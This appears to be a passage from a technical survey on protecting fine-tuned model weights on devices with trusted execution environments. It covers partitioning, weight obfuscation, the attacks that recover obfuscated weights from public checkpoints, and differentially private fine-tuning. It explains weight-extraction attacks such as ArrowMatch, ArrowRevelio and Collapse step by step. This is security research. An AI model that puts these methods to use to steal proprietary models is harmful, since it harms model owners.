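The baseline also assumes that the model returns only a label. Zhang and colleagues checked 24 popular Android apps that perform tasks such as face and speech recognition, and all 24 returned only a label, which supports the assumption for Fernhill's classifier. The assumption doesn't fit a chatbot, because a competitor can train a model on its long answers no matter how well the TEE hides the weights.

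The 50.00% result for membership inference shows only that one method, which first builds a surrogate, did no better than guessing with so few labels. A method that used the private model's labels directly might do better, and TEESlice is not designed to stop it.

### Language models and shielded adapters

Zhang and colleagues also tested TEESlice on BART, a language model from 2019, using three standard language tasks. The attacker's surrogate averaged 55.49% against TEESlice, 56.05% against a fully hidden model and 81.46% with no protection. On SST-2, a task of classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the surrogate reached 50.92% against both TEESlice and the fully hidden model, which is about as good as guessing. The comparison would therefore show a large leak but not a small one.

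Larger language models suit this approach well, because many owners already fine-tune them with LoRA, whose small trained matrices, called adapters, are separate from the public weights. For an input $h$, the layer computes

$$W_{\text{priv}}\,h = W_{\text{pub}}\,h + B(Ah)$$

The graphics processor can compute the first term on masked data while the TEE computes the second. With the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and rank 8 from the first section, the TEE does 65,536 multiplications and the graphics processor does 16.8 million. Li and colleagues adapted TEESlice in this way and report that it protects large language models as effectively as hiding the entire model would.

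Traffic between the secure hardware and the graphics processor is a bigger problem than the amount of computation. A language model generates one token at a time, and for each token, data has to cross between the two at every layer that has an adapter. A 200-token answer from a model with 32 such layers therefore takes at least 6,400 round trips.

In *AegisGuard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reduce the traffic by moving some adapters back out of the TEE. During training, they add noise to the adapters and use reinforcement learning to rank them by how much each matters for model stealing. They shrink the most sensitive adapters by pruning, hide them in the TEE, and leave the rest on the graphics processor. They report a surrogate accuracy of around 39%, the same as with all adapters hidden, while responses were two to three times faster and the TEE needed a quarter of the memory.

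This gives up TEESlice's main advantage. The adapters outside the TEE were trained on private data, so the claim that they reveal nothing useful is again supported only by experiments with particular attacks. AegisGuard also chooses which adapters to hide by their effect on model stealing, and those may not be the ones that reveal the most about individual records. The two risks were clearly in different places in the image models, where hiding deep layers stopped membership inference with 17% of the computation in the TEE but needed 82% to stop stealing. An owner with sensitive training data would need to test the exposed adapters separately for membership leaks, including against an attacker who has the public base model.

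Other recent systems use different rules to choose which parts to protect. *TensorShield* (2025) hides the blocks of weights it identifies as critical, and compares the result with the same baseline of hiding the whole model. *SecureInfer* (2025) puts a language model's LoRA adapters in the TEE with other sensitive components, such as its attention projections, and reports running up to 4.7 times as fast as a model entirely inside the TEE.

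A model's owner wouldn't need to decide which weights are safe to expose if secure hardware were fast enough to protect the whole model. *TZ-LLM* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) keeps a phone's language model under TrustZone's protection and lets the TEE share the phone's neural processor with ordinary apps.

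## Recovering disguised weights by comparing them with the public checkpoint

TEESlice exposes only public weights, but it requires the owner to train the model in a special way. With weight obfuscation, the owner fine-tunes the model as usual and disguises the private weights before they leave the trusted execution environment (TEE). The graphics processor multiplies with the disguised weights, and the TEE corrects the result. A clinic that reads the memory of Fernhill's tablet then finds all the private weights, but in a form that seems useless.

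The clinic can also download the public checkpoint, the published file of weights that Fernhill started from. If it doesn't know which model Fernhill used, it can try to identify it first. Since 2025, researchers have used comparisons with public checkpoints to undo most of the disguises that require little computation, including one designed to resist such comparisons.

### Why the disguise has to be cheap

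A linear layer with input $X$ and weights $W$ computes $XW$. In BERT-base, each token is a row of 768 numbers in $X$, and many of the weight matrices are 768 × 768. Each of the 768 columns of such a matrix produces one output value and takes 768 multiplications, so a layer of this size needs 589,824 multiplications per token.

Adding a random number to every weight would be the safest disguise. The graphics processor would compute $X(W+R)$, and the TEE would subtract $XR$. But computing $XR$ takes as much work as computing $XW$, so the owner would gain nothing by using the graphics processor. In *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) use this example to explain why designers settle for more structured disguises. They found that seven published schemes rely on only four operations. In the table, $Y$ is the result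 that the graphics processor returns.

| Operation | Disguised weights | How the TEE recovers $XW$ | TEE multiplications per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation: reorder the columns | $W\Pi$ | $Y\Pi^{-1}$ | none |
| Scaling: multiply each column by a secret number | $WD$ | $YD^{-1}$ | 768 |
| Sparse mask: change a few weights | $W+S$ | $Y-XS$ | 5,898 if $S$ changes 1% of the weights |
| Low-rank mask: add a matrix built from two thin ones | $W+AB^{\mathsf T}$ | $Y-(XA)B^{\mathsf T}$ | 1,536 for each unit of rank |

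$\Pi$ is a permutation matrix, $D$ is diagonal, and $S$ is almost all zeros. The rank of the last mask is the number of columns in $A$ and in $B$. The TEE also has to hide the layer's inputs and outputs, with one-time pads like those in TEESlice.

Designers usually tested such schemes by training a surrogate that started from the disguised weights. These surrogates did badly, often worse than ones trained from the public model, but the simulated attacker had not tried to remove the disguise.

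### Fine-tuning barely turns the weights

*Game of Arrows* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) presents an attack called ArrowMatch, which treats each column of weights as an arrow. Permutation moves the arrow to another place in the matrix and scaling changes its length, but neither changes its direction.

Fine-tuning hardly changes a column's direction either. Wang and colleagues measured this with cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between two columns. The average distance between a fine-tuned column and its public original was 0.0006, an angle of about 2 degrees. The second-closest public column was at a distance of 0.80, and a random one at 0.995. Two unrelated columns of this length are almost always nearly at right angles, a distance close to 1, because they can differ in so many ways.

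For each disguised column $i$, the attacker therefore looks for the public column that points in the most similar direction:

$$\sigma(i)=\arg\max_j\;\cos\big(w^{\text{obf}}_i,\;w^{\text{pub}}_j\big)$$

The attacker moves the disguised column back to position $\sigma(i)$ and rescales it to the length of its public counterpart. The attacker then adjusts the lengths by training briefly on the private model's outputs, using as few queries as the attacks on split models.

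Take a matrix with three columns of three weights. The owner scales the private columns by 0.5, 3 and 2 and changes their order:

| Column | Public | Private | Disguised | New position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2.1, 1, 4) | (2, 1, 4) | (1, 0.5, 2) | second |
| 2 | (−2, 1.1, 0.9) | (−2, 1, 1) | (−6, 3, 3) | third |
| 3 | (0.1, −2, 0) | (0, −2, 0) | (0, −4, 0) | first |

The attacker sees (−6, 3, 3) in third position and compares it with the public columns. The cosines are 0.07, 1.00 and −0.45, so it must come from column 2. The other two disguised columns match just as clearly. The disguised column has length 7.35 and public column 2 has length 2.45, so the attacker multiplies by 2.45/7.35 and gets (−2.00, 1.00, 1.00). This is the private column, including the small changes that fine-tuning made to the public values of 1.1 and 0.9. The private information comes from the disguised weights,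 and the attacker uses the public checkpoint only to put the columns in order and estimate their lengths.

Wang and colleagues attacked five schemes on 12 combinations of model and task. The attack put at least 99.98% of the columns back in the right place. On average, the surrogate's accuracy was 1.67 times that of an attacker who had only the public model and the private model's answers. With no protection at all, the figure was 1.70. The table shows three of the combinations, with TransLinkGuard, which permutes the weights, as the older scheme:

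| Surrogate's accuracy | ViT-Base, CIFAR-100 | BERT-base, SST-2 | GPT2-XL, SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 92.76% | 91.86% | 94.95% |
| Only the answers visible | 44.08% | 55.28% | 66.97% |
| TransLinkGuard, disguised weights used as they are | 5.37% | 50.92% | 50.92% |
| TransLinkGuard, ArrowMatch | 89.89% | 91.74% | 94.95% |
| ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch | 55.23% | 73.51% | 60.21% |

One of the five schemes, TSQP, already penalizes similarity between the private and public weights during training. This barely helped, and the average was still 1.64 times the black-box baseline. The penalty can't be large, because the private model needs the general knowledge in the public weights to be accurate. Fine-tuning with LoRA didn't prevent the attack either.

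ArrowMatch needs a public original for each column. Wang and colleagues accept that the low-compute schemes may still be adequate for a model trained from scratch. Fernhill's new last layer has no public original either, so the clinic would have to learn that layer from the tablet's outputs, as it would against DarkneTZ.

### A mask shared by every column

Wang and colleagues' own defence, ArrowCloak (the last row of the table), changes the directions as well. The owner mixes the private columns into a secret vector $v=\sum_j k_j w_j$, adds a different multiple of it to each scaled column, and then permutes the result:

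$$w^{\text{obf}}_i = p_i\,w_i + q_i\,v$$

For an input $x$, the TEE computes $x\cdot v$ once and uses it to correct every column. For column $i$, it subtracts $q_i(x\cdot v)$ from the graphics processor's result and then divides by $p_i$.

In the example, the three private columns sum to $v=(0,0,5)$. With a multiple of 4, the disguised version of column 2 becomes (−6, 3, 3) + 4 × (0, 0, 5) = (−6, 3, 23). For the input (1, 2, 1), the graphics processor returns 23. The TEE computes $x\cdot v=5$, subtracts 4 × 5 and divides by 3, which gives 1. Multiplying the input by the private column directly gives the same answer, −2 + 2 + 1 = 1.

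With multiples of 1 and 2 for columns 1 and 3, all three disguised columns are now closest in direction to public column 1. The column (−6, 3, 23) has a cosine of 0.74 with public column 1 and 0.61 with public column 2. An attacker using ArrowMatch would misplace two of the three columns.

ArrowCloak reduced ArrowMatch's average result to 1.10 times the black-box baseline. Wang and colleagues describe this as 6.5 times better than the best earlier scheme, because ArrowMatch exceeded the baseline by an average of 10% instead of 65%. Some cases still leaked clearly, such as BERT-base on SST-2, where ArrowMatch reached 73.51% against a baseline of 55.28%.

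With ArrowCloak, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input on a desktop computer using Intel's SGX, compared with 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds with undisguised weights.

### The claim of cryptographic hardness

Wang and colleagues also argued that recovering the weights would be as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem on which much modern cryptography relies. An attacker in LWE receives many equations about a secret list of numbers $s$:

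$$b=\langle a,s\rangle+e \bmod q$$

Here $a$ is a known list of random numbers, $e$ is a small random error and $q$ is a fixed whole number. Given enough equations, we could find $s$ with ordinary algebra if there were no errors, but nobody knows an efficient way to find it when suitable errors are added.

To connect this with ArrowCloak, let $H$ be the matrix that combines all the secret scaling, masking and reordering, so that $W_{\text{obf}}=W_{\text{priv}}H$. Then

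$$W_{\text{pub}}=W_{\text{obf}}H^{-1}+(W_{\text{pub}}-W_{\text{priv}})$$

Recovering the weights resembles the learning with errors (LWE) problem. The attacker knows $W_{\text{pub}}$ and $W_{\text{obf}}$, the secret is $H^{-1}$, and the error is the fine-tuning difference with its sign reversed. Wang and colleagues converted the weights to integers and checked that the errors were roughly normally distributed and spread widely enough.

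In *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) first object that this reduction runs in the wrong direction. To prove that ArrowCloak is at least as hard to break as LWE is to solve, Wang and colleagues would have to show that anyone who could break ArrowCloak could also solve LWE. They showed only that the attacker's problem can take the form of an LWE problem, but so can easy problems, such as an equation with zero error.

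The conversion to whole numbers also fails. It multiplies every matrix by the same factor, but a product of two converted matrices contains that factor twice. With a factor of 1,024, the equation 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 becomes the false equation 512 × 512 = 256. Cryptographers can correct for this, but the published argument doesn't include a correction.

Standard LWE also requires the known numbers to be random and independent of the errors. In ArrowCloak, both depend on the private weights. The errors also didn't reliably follow a normal curve. They passed the test for normality in all 73 protected layers of a BERT model, but in only 1 of 48 in an image model and in none of the 128 layers of either of two image generators. The required spread is easy to reach because a larger conversion factor increases the errors' spread.

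These objections show that the argument doesn't prove ArrowCloak secure, but they don't show that anyone can break it. The same is true of a separate criticism in MOSAIC, a preprint that Chiang and others released on 31 July 2026. According to Liu and colleagues, MOSAIC shows that an observer can tell the real results from those produced by replacing the fine-tuning difference with fresh random noise.

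### Removing the mask

Liu and colleagues' attack, ArrowRevelio (August 2026), exploits the fact that every column's mask points in the same direction. One masked column doesn't reveal that direction, but hundreds of them together do:

1. The attacker subtracts the average column from every disguised column and applies singular value decomposition (SVD). This finds the direction in which the columns vary most, which is almost exactly that of the mask.
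2. They remove whatever lies along that direction from both the disguised columns and the public ones.
3. They match the remaining parts by cosine, using an algorithm that finds the best overall pairing and uses each column only once.
4. For each pair, they estimate the scale and the amount of mask by least squares, subtract the mask and undo the scaling.

In the example, the mask lies along the third coordinate, so the attacker can remove it by ignoring that coordinate everywhere. (Three columns are too few for SVD to find the direction accurately, so suppose the attacker already has it.) The table gives each disguised column's cosines with public columns 1, 2 and 3:

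| Disguised column | Comes from | Cosines with the mask | Cosines after removing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −4, 10) | column 3 | 0.72, 0.17, 0.37 | −0.43, −0.48, **1.00** |
| (1, 0.5, 7) | column 1 | 0.93, 0.28, −0.06 | **1.00**, −0.57, −0.40 |
| (−6, 3, 23) | column 2 | 0.74, 0.61, −0.14 | −0.62, **1.00**, −0.49 |

The correct pairs stand out again. For column 2, least squares gives a scale of 2.94, and the recovered column is (−2.04, 1.02, 0.90). The true private column is (−2, 1, 1). The first two numbers are close, but the third is the public value, 0.9. The attacker can't tell how much of the 23 came from the mask, so any change fine-tuning made along the mask's direction is lost. In a real layer with 768 directions, losing one matters little.

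SVD works better on wider matrices. The mask's contribution to the variation grows with the number of columns and with the squared length of $v$, which tends to grow too because $v$ is itself a sum of columns. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of the mask in this calculation and $\delta$ the strength of everything else. Liu and colleagues prove that the angle $\theta$ between the estimated and true directions satisfies

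$$\sin^2\theta\le\frac{2\delta}{\lambda}$$

In the three models measured, $\delta/\lambda$ was at most 0.00059, so the formula guarantees an error below 2 degrees. The largest error found was 0.032 degrees.

They tested six combinations of model and task and put 99.92% to 100% of the columns back in the right place. The recovered models behaved much like the originals:

| Private model | Its accuracy | Recovered model's accuracy | Agreement |
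|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, CIFAR-100 | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-base, SST-2 | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, SST-2 | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

A model that outlines polyps in medical images reached 98.35% agreement. Results were weaker for two image generators, whose pictures kept the main subject but differed visibly in detail.

The attack doesn't need to query the private model, so limiting or monitoring queries can't prevent it. It took 11.5 seconds on BERT-base, the model whose errors had passed all of Wang and colleagues' tests. Passing those tests therefore gave no protection.

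The attacker needs the right checkpoint. When Liu and colleagues used an independently trained model with GPT-2's architecture instead, they placed only 0.09% of the columns correctly, about what guessing would give. But an attacker can tell when the checkpoint is wrong. The average gap in cosine similarity between a column's best and second-best matches was 0.80 with the right checkpoint and 0.009 with the wrong one. An attacker can therefore try several candidates without querying the private model.

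### Masks with more directions

ArrowRevelio loses whatever private information lies along the mask, so an owner could use a mask with more directions. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-base with SST-2. The last column gives the TEE's work to correct for the mask, as a share of the work of running all the protected multiplications itself:

| Rank of the mask | Columns placed correctly | Agreement with private model | Correction work |
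|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.05% | 100% |

SST-2 has only two labels, so 48.05% agreement is no better than guessing. But at rank 512, the correction takes the TEE as much arithmetic as doing the multiplications itself, so the owner gains nothing by using the graphics processor. The percentages for the TEE's work measure operations, not running time, which depends on the hardware.

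Even these agreement figures may understate the risk, because the attacker still knew where nearly every column belonged and had not queried the private model. Training the recovered model on a few hundred of the private model's answers, as in ArrowMatch, could bring it closer to the original.

### Comparing several disguised copies

Many schemes change their secret numbers from time to time so that an attacker can't study one disguise for long. Collapse, an attack that Zhou and colleagues published in September 2026, exploits these changes.

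They first showed that any cheap combination of the four operations has the form

$$W_{\text{obf}}=(W+S+L)\,D\,\Pi$$

where $L$ is a low-rank mask. The order of the operations doesn't matter much. For example, $(W+L)D=WD+LD$, and $LD$ is still a low-rank mask. ArrowCloak fits the formula with no sparse mask, and a scheme that only permutes has no masks or scaling. An attack on the general form therefore covers all of these schemes.

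Collapse needs at least four differently disguised copies of the same private weights. A clinic can collect them by recording the tablet's memory each time the secrets change. The sparse mask is the same in every copy.

The attacker first works out which columns correspond across two copies. Suppose they take 80 columns from each copy of a BERT-base layer with masks of rank 2. If both sets come from the same 80 private columns, the 160 disguised columns span only 84 dimensions: 80 for the private columns and 2 for each copy's mask. If the sets share only 79 private columns, they contain 81 distinct ones and span 85 dimensions. The attacker can therefore measure the overlap by counting dimensions. They start with random sets, which usually have some columns in common, and swap columns until the overlap is complete. They then remove or add one column at a time to find the individual pairs.

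Next, the attacker finds the masks' directions. These are the only directions shared by separate blocks of columns from the same pair of copies. ArrowRevelio works from a single copy, so it can't recover private information along the mask. With several copies, the masks cover different directions, so the attacker can use one pair of copies to recover what is hidden in another.

The attacker uses the public checkpoint only at the end, first to restore the columns' original order by cosine similarity, as in ArrowMatch, and then to find weights that differ unusually from the public values. The sparse mask probably changed these weights, so the attacker replaces them with the public values. Finally, the attacker trains the model on a small amount of task data, up to 1% of the size of the original training set.

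Zhou and colleagues tested the attack on four transformers with up to 1.54 billion weights:

| Disguise | Average accuracy of surrogate |
|---|---|
| None | 91.11% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.63% |
| ArrowCloak | 90.33% |
| All four operations together | 89.97% |
| Only the answers visible | 62.51% |

LoRO, presented at NeurIPS 2025, changes its low-rank mask regularly, which gives the attacker the copies they need. The results come from single runs, so small differences between schemes mean little. The tests covered only how each scheme disguises its weights, not the original systems' other protections.

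Changing the secrets often gives the attacker more copies to compare. Collapse couldn't compare masks if the owner never changed them, but ArrowRevelio needs only one copy. Higher ranks would also limit Collapse, because its method for finding the masks needs six independent directions for each unit of rank. In a layer with 768 directions, the method as described can't work beyond rank 128. At that rank, the TEE's correction already takes a quarter of the work that the owner hoped to move to the graphics processor.

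### Mixing the columns

Zhou and colleagues propose two new operations that mix weights together. The first replaces each column with a combination of two private columns, each multiplied by a secret number. The second also mixes the rows:

$$W_{\text{obf}}=M_X^{-1}\,(W+L+S)\,M_W$$

Both $M_X$ and $M_W$ have only a few non-zero entries in each row and column, so the TEE can apply and undo them with little computation. One block of BERT-base took 903 milliseconds, about the same as ArrowCloak's 923.

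The row mixing is important because column mixing alone leaves the public originals easy to identify. If an owner mixes two unrelated columns of equal length in equal amounts, the result has a cosine of about 0.71 with each of them, but close to zero with the hundreds of other public columns.

With both operations, the surrogate's accuracy under Collapse averaged 1.00 times the black-box baseline. This average includes three cases in which the disguised weights made the surrogate less accurate than the baseline. A sensible attacker would ignore the weights in those cases and use only the answers. If each of those cases counts as 1, the average rises to 1.06. In the worst case for the owner, a Qwen model on SST-2, the surrogate reached 66.94% against a baseline of 51.17%.

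Zhou and colleagues tested the new operations only against the existing version of Collapse, which wasn't designed to undo this kind of mixing, and they don't claim that the operations are secure against every attack. ArrowCloak had also looked strong against the attack that came before it.

An older scheme, GroupCover, mixes larger groups of columns, which hides their directions better but requires more computation inside the TEE. GroupCover also groups columns that are close together instead of choosing them at random. Zhou and colleagues point out that an attacker might guess the groups from the public checkpoint, since the distances between its columns are nearly the same as those between the private columns.

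### An attack that needs no public checkpoint

ArrowMatch has no public checkpoint to compare with a model trained from scratch, but such a model may still be vulnerable if its designers reuse random masks on the data. Saini and colleagues' February 2026 attack on TransLinkGuard exploits that reuse, so it works without a public checkpoint. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the model's architecture and how the protection works, and can watch and alter everything outside the TEE.

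Since TransLinkGuard only reorders the weights, an attacker who recovers the order has the exact private weights and doesn't need to estimate lengths or train a surrogate. Saini and colleagues report that the method extends to models with 405 billion weights.

Fresh masks would stop Saini and colleagues' attack on TransLinkGuard, which relies on reused masks, but ArrowMatch would still work on any version fine-tuned from a public model. Training from scratch would stop ArrowMatch, but it would cost far more than fine-tuning and wouldn't prevent the attack on reused masks. Parts of the newer attacks also work without a public checkpoint. ArrowRevelio finds the mask's direction from the disguised weights alone, and Collapse uses only the disguised copies until its final stage.

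### Processors that need no disguise

A model's owner doesn't have to disguise the weights if the graphics processor is inside the protected area. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell processors support this under the name confidential computing. They can work with protected virtual machines on Intel or AMD processors, so the device's owner can't read the weights in either place. Researchers have proposed similar designs for other hardware, including ACAI for Arm devices.

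Mature support is still largely limited to Nvidia's recent server processors, according to Liu and colleagues. A company that runs its model on a customer's servers may be able to use them, but Fernhill can't put one in a tablet. Wang and colleagues note most of these designs also require changes to the hardware and its built-in software, so an update can't add the protection to ordinary graphics processors people already own.

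Confidential accelerators eliminate the exposed weights that all these attacks depend on, but the owner has to trust more hardware. Wang et al., Liu et al. and Zhou et al. all assume that the TEE is secure and do not consider side channels. Zhou et al. cite other work that recovered model weights through side channels, including one attack that read the traffic between the CPU and GPU.

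## Differentially private training on top of public weights

Differential privacy puts a mathematical limit on what a model's weights reveal about its training data. The limit holds even if a clinic reads every weight from one of Fernhill's tablets, but it doesn't stop the clinic from copying the model.

Differentially private training usually makes a model less accurate. Starting from public weights recovers most of the lost accuracy on standard benchmarks, but researchers disagree about how private the resulting model is and whether the improvement extends to sensitive data.

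### What the guarantee promises

Suppose Fernhill trains its model once with a certain photograph and once without it. Training involves random choices, so each run could produce many different models. Let $D$ and $D'$ be two training sets that differ in one record, and let $M$ be the training procedure. $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set $S$ of possible trained models,

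$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means that any one record hardly affects which model training produces. The second parameter, $\delta$, allows for rare failures of this guarantee. Researchers usually set it below one divided by the number of records, which for Fernhill's 9,000 photographs is about 0.00011.

The definition limits every membership attack. If $S$ contains all the models for which an attack says "yes, this record was a member", the inequality says that the true-positive rate is at most $e^{\varepsilon}$ times the false-positive rate, plus $\delta$. Ignoring $\delta$, an attack with a 1% false-positive rate has these limits:

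| $\varepsilon$ | $e^{\varepsilon}$ | Most members the attack can identify |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 20.1 | 20.1% |
| 8 | 2,981 | practically all |

Many published results use $\varepsilon = 8$, a value at which the proof guarantees almost no protection against such an attack. Real attacks are usually much less successful than the limit allows, because the limit assumes an attacker with unlimited computing power who may know every other record.

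The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If Fernhill protects single photographs with $\varepsilon = 2$ and a patient has five in the training set, the standard bound for that patient is $\varepsilon = 10$, with a larger $\delta$. Fernhill would do better to treat all of a patient's photographs as one record.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). A record's gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that shows how the model's loss on that record changes with each weight. Each training step works as follows:

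1. The owner picks a random batch of about $B$ records.
2. They compute each record's gradient separately and shrink any gradient longer than $C$ to length $C$.
3. They add up the clipped gradients and add random noise with standard deviation $\sigma C$ to every entry.
4. They divide by $B$ and move the weights a small step in the opposite direction.

De, Berrada and colleagues (2022), in *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, give a formula for this step that is equivalent to

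$$w_{\text{new}}=w-\frac{\eta}{B}\Big(\sum_{i} a_i\,g_i+\sigma C z\Big),\qquad a_i=\min\Big(1,\;\frac{C}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\Big)$$

where $w$ is the list of weights, $\eta$ is the step size, $g_i$ is the gradient of record $i$ in the batch and $a_i$ is the factor that shrinks it. The noise $z$ contains one random number per weight, drawn from a standard normal curve. With $C=1$, a photograph with the gradient (3, 4), which has length 5, contributes (0.6, 0.8). No photograph can change the sum by more than 1, and the noise hides a change of that size.

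Every step leaks a little information. A program called a privacy accountant works out the total $\varepsilon$ from the noise, the share of the data in each batch and the number of steps. More steps therefore require more noise or a larger $\varepsilon$.

Some common parts of neural networks don't fit this scheme. Batch normalisation, which ResNet-50 uses, combines information from all the images in a batch, so one photograph can affect the gradients of the others. Fernhill would have to keep those layers' averages at their public values or choose a public model with a different kind of normalisation.

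### Why pretrained models tolerate the noise

Suppose a batch has 1,000 records and $C=1$. The clipped gradients sum to a vector of length at most 1,000, reached only if they all point the same way. Noise with standard deviation 1 on each weight has a length of about $\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000}=1{,}000$ for a million weights and about 100 for 10,000 weights. If Fernhill trained all 23.5 million of ResNet-50's adapted weights, the noise would have a length of about 4,850, compared with 111 if it trained only the new last layer.

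This calculation led many researchers to expect private training to fail on large models. *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (Li, Tramèr and colleagues, 2021) reported that larger language models did better than smaller ones when fine-tuned at the same $\varepsilon$. Training fewer weights didn't reliably help. Li, Tramèr and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write restaurant descriptions from tables of facts and scored the results by BLEU, which measures overlap with human-written text on a scale from 0 to 100. At $\varepsilon=3$, training all 125 million weights gave a score of 61.5, while LoRA, which trained about 150,000, gave 58.2. At $\varepsilon=8$, the two were almost equal.

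The total length of the noise is a poor measure of how much it harms the model. In any single direction, including that of the gradient, the noise has a standard deviation of 1 no matter how many weights the model has. Most of the length comes from small movements in a huge number of other directions, many of which may hardly affect the model's outputs.

Bu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-training Differentially Private Models with Limited Public Data*, make this more precise. They approximate the expected improvement in the loss from one step as

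$$\Delta L\approx \eta c\,\lVert G\rVert^2-\frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(c^2\,G^{\mathsf T}HG+\frac{c^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}+\frac{\sigma^2\,\mathrm{tr}(H)}{B^2}\right)$$

$G$ is the true average gradient, $\Sigma$ describes how gradients vary between records, and $c$ is the average factor by which clipping shrinks the gradients. $H$ contains the curvature of the loss, and $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is the sum of the curvature over all directions. The privacy noise appears only in the last term. If a million-weight model has a curvature of 1 in every direction, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is 1,000,000. If it has a curvature of 1 in 100 directions and is almost flat in the rest, $\mathrm{tr}(H)$ is about 100, and the same noise increases the loss by about one ten-thousandth as much.

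When Bu and colleagues trained an image model from random weights, the total curvature rose within five passes over the data and stayed high for a long time. It fell quickly when they fine-tuned a pretrained model. Clipping alone slowed training very little in either case. The formula is an approximation that works best when each step changes the weights very little, but it explains why noise damages pretraining much more than fine-tuning.

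Li and colleagues also found that the small batches and low learning rates normally used for fine-tuning work badly with the noise added for privacy. A larger batch helps because the noise doesn't grow in proportion to the number of gradients in the batch. They also got better results by making the new task resemble pretraining. To classify film reviews, for example, they had the model fill in the missing word in "It is ___" and compared the probabilities of "awesome" and "terrible".

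### The gain from public pretraining

In 2024, Bu and colleagues still put private accuracy on CIFAR-10 without public data at below 70% for $\varepsilon=8$, compared with over 95% for ordinary training. That figure was already out of date. De and colleagues had reached 81.4% in 2022, against a previous best of 71.7%, and another group soon raised it to 82.5% by adding one more technique to theirs. The gain came from larger batches, better normalisation and several altered copies of each image, among other changes. Public pretraining added much more:

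| Task | $\varepsilon$ | Without public data | With public pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 56.8% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 81.4% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet | 8 | 32.4% | 86.7% |
| Restaurant descriptions (BLEU) | 3 | 15.5 | 61.5 |

The last row comes from Li and colleagues, and the others come from De and colleagues. The ImageNet model was pretrained on JFT-4B, Google's collection of about 4 billion labelled images. Fine-tuning the same model on ImageNet without privacy gave 88.5% accuracy, less than two points above the private result.

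Pretraining can matter far more for differentially private training than for ordinary training. With ordinary training on the restaurant task, GPT-2 scored 69.5 starting from public weights and 65.7 starting from random ones, a gap of about 4 points. With private training at $\varepsilon=3$, the gap was 46 points.

The stated values of $\varepsilon$ are slightly too low, because trying many settings on private data also leaks information. De and colleagues didn't count this leakage. Li and colleagues tuned their settings on the restaurant task and reused nearly all of them elsewhere, which limits the problem to that task.

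### The privacy of web data

Results like these suggested that private learning was close to solved. In *Position* (2022, presented at ICML 2024), Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini objected that researchers were treating the web as free of privacy concerns. Fine-tuning a web-pretrained model with differential privacy gives no privacy guarantee to the people in the web data.

Their main example is a real person, Peter W., whose phone number GPT-2 can reproduce. He had posted it with some technical documents years earlier. Suppose a company fine-tunes GPT-2 on private messages with $\varepsilon=0.1$, a very strict setting, and advertises the model as privacy-preserving. The model could still complete "The phone number of Peter W. is" correctly, and the company's guarantee would hold because it covers only the private messages.

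Peter W. posted the number himself, but GPT-2's training data also included the transcript of a private group conversation about politics, whose participants probably didn't know it had been published. Image collections have similar problems. ImageNet contains pictures of children and nudity, and CIFAR-10 was drawn from a collection that its creators withdrew after others found offensive images in it.

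One reply is that the harm came from publishing the information, not from training on it. Tramèr and colleagues answer that a model can spread the information much further, and compare this to doxing, where someone gathers scattered public details about a person and posts them in one place. They also doubt that it would be enough for companies to explain the guarantee better, since people already struggle to understand differential privacy when only one dataset is involved. They fear that disappointed users would stop trusting differential privacy even where it does protect everyone, such as in a census.

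Li and colleagues, who included Tramèr, had already warned in 2021 that web text may contain personal details and had recommended more carefully chosen public data. The position paper mainly adds an objection to the label, and doesn't dispute the mathematics. Fernhill could answer much of this objection by stating that $\varepsilon$ covers only its patients' photographs. That would be honest towards the patients, but it would not protect anyone whose picture is in ImageNet.

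The objection is stronger for language models, which can repeat their training text, than for a classifier that returns one of six diagnoses. It also applies to an owner whose records are on the web. If one of Fernhill's referral letters had leaked and entered the public model's training data, private fine-tuning couldn't remove it from the weights.

### Benchmarks that resemble the pretraining data

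Tramèr and colleagues also doubt that the usual benchmarks show how well the method would work on sensitive data. All ten of CIFAR-10's classes are also classes in ImageNet, so a model pretrained on ImageNet already recognises cats and aeroplanes. Private fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 mostly teaches it to recognise them in smaller pictures.

CLIP shows how little the private data can contribute. It classified 96.2% of CIFAR-10's test images correctly without training on any CIFAR-10 images, which amounts to $\varepsilon=0$. De and colleagues' best result, with $\varepsilon=8$, was only half a percentage point higher. The ImageNet experiments were even odder, because they treated ImageNet, which anyone can download, as private and a dataset that Google has never released as public.

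Medical images may have less in common with web training data. BASIC-L, which classifies images without task-specific training, reached only 59.6% accuracy on PCam, where guessing gives about 50%. (The position paper calls PCam a skin-lesion dataset, but its images show lymph-node tissue under a microscope.) The paper distinguishes two possible worlds: "Transfermania", where public data represents sensitive tasks well, and "Privacyland", where it doesn't. According to the paper, nobody could tell which one we live in without better tests.

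Berrada and colleagues provided some evidence for Transfermania in 2023, when they privately fine-tuned pretrained models on chest X-rays and came close to the best non-private results. But they didn't train a private model from scratch for comparison, so it was unclear how much the public data contributed.

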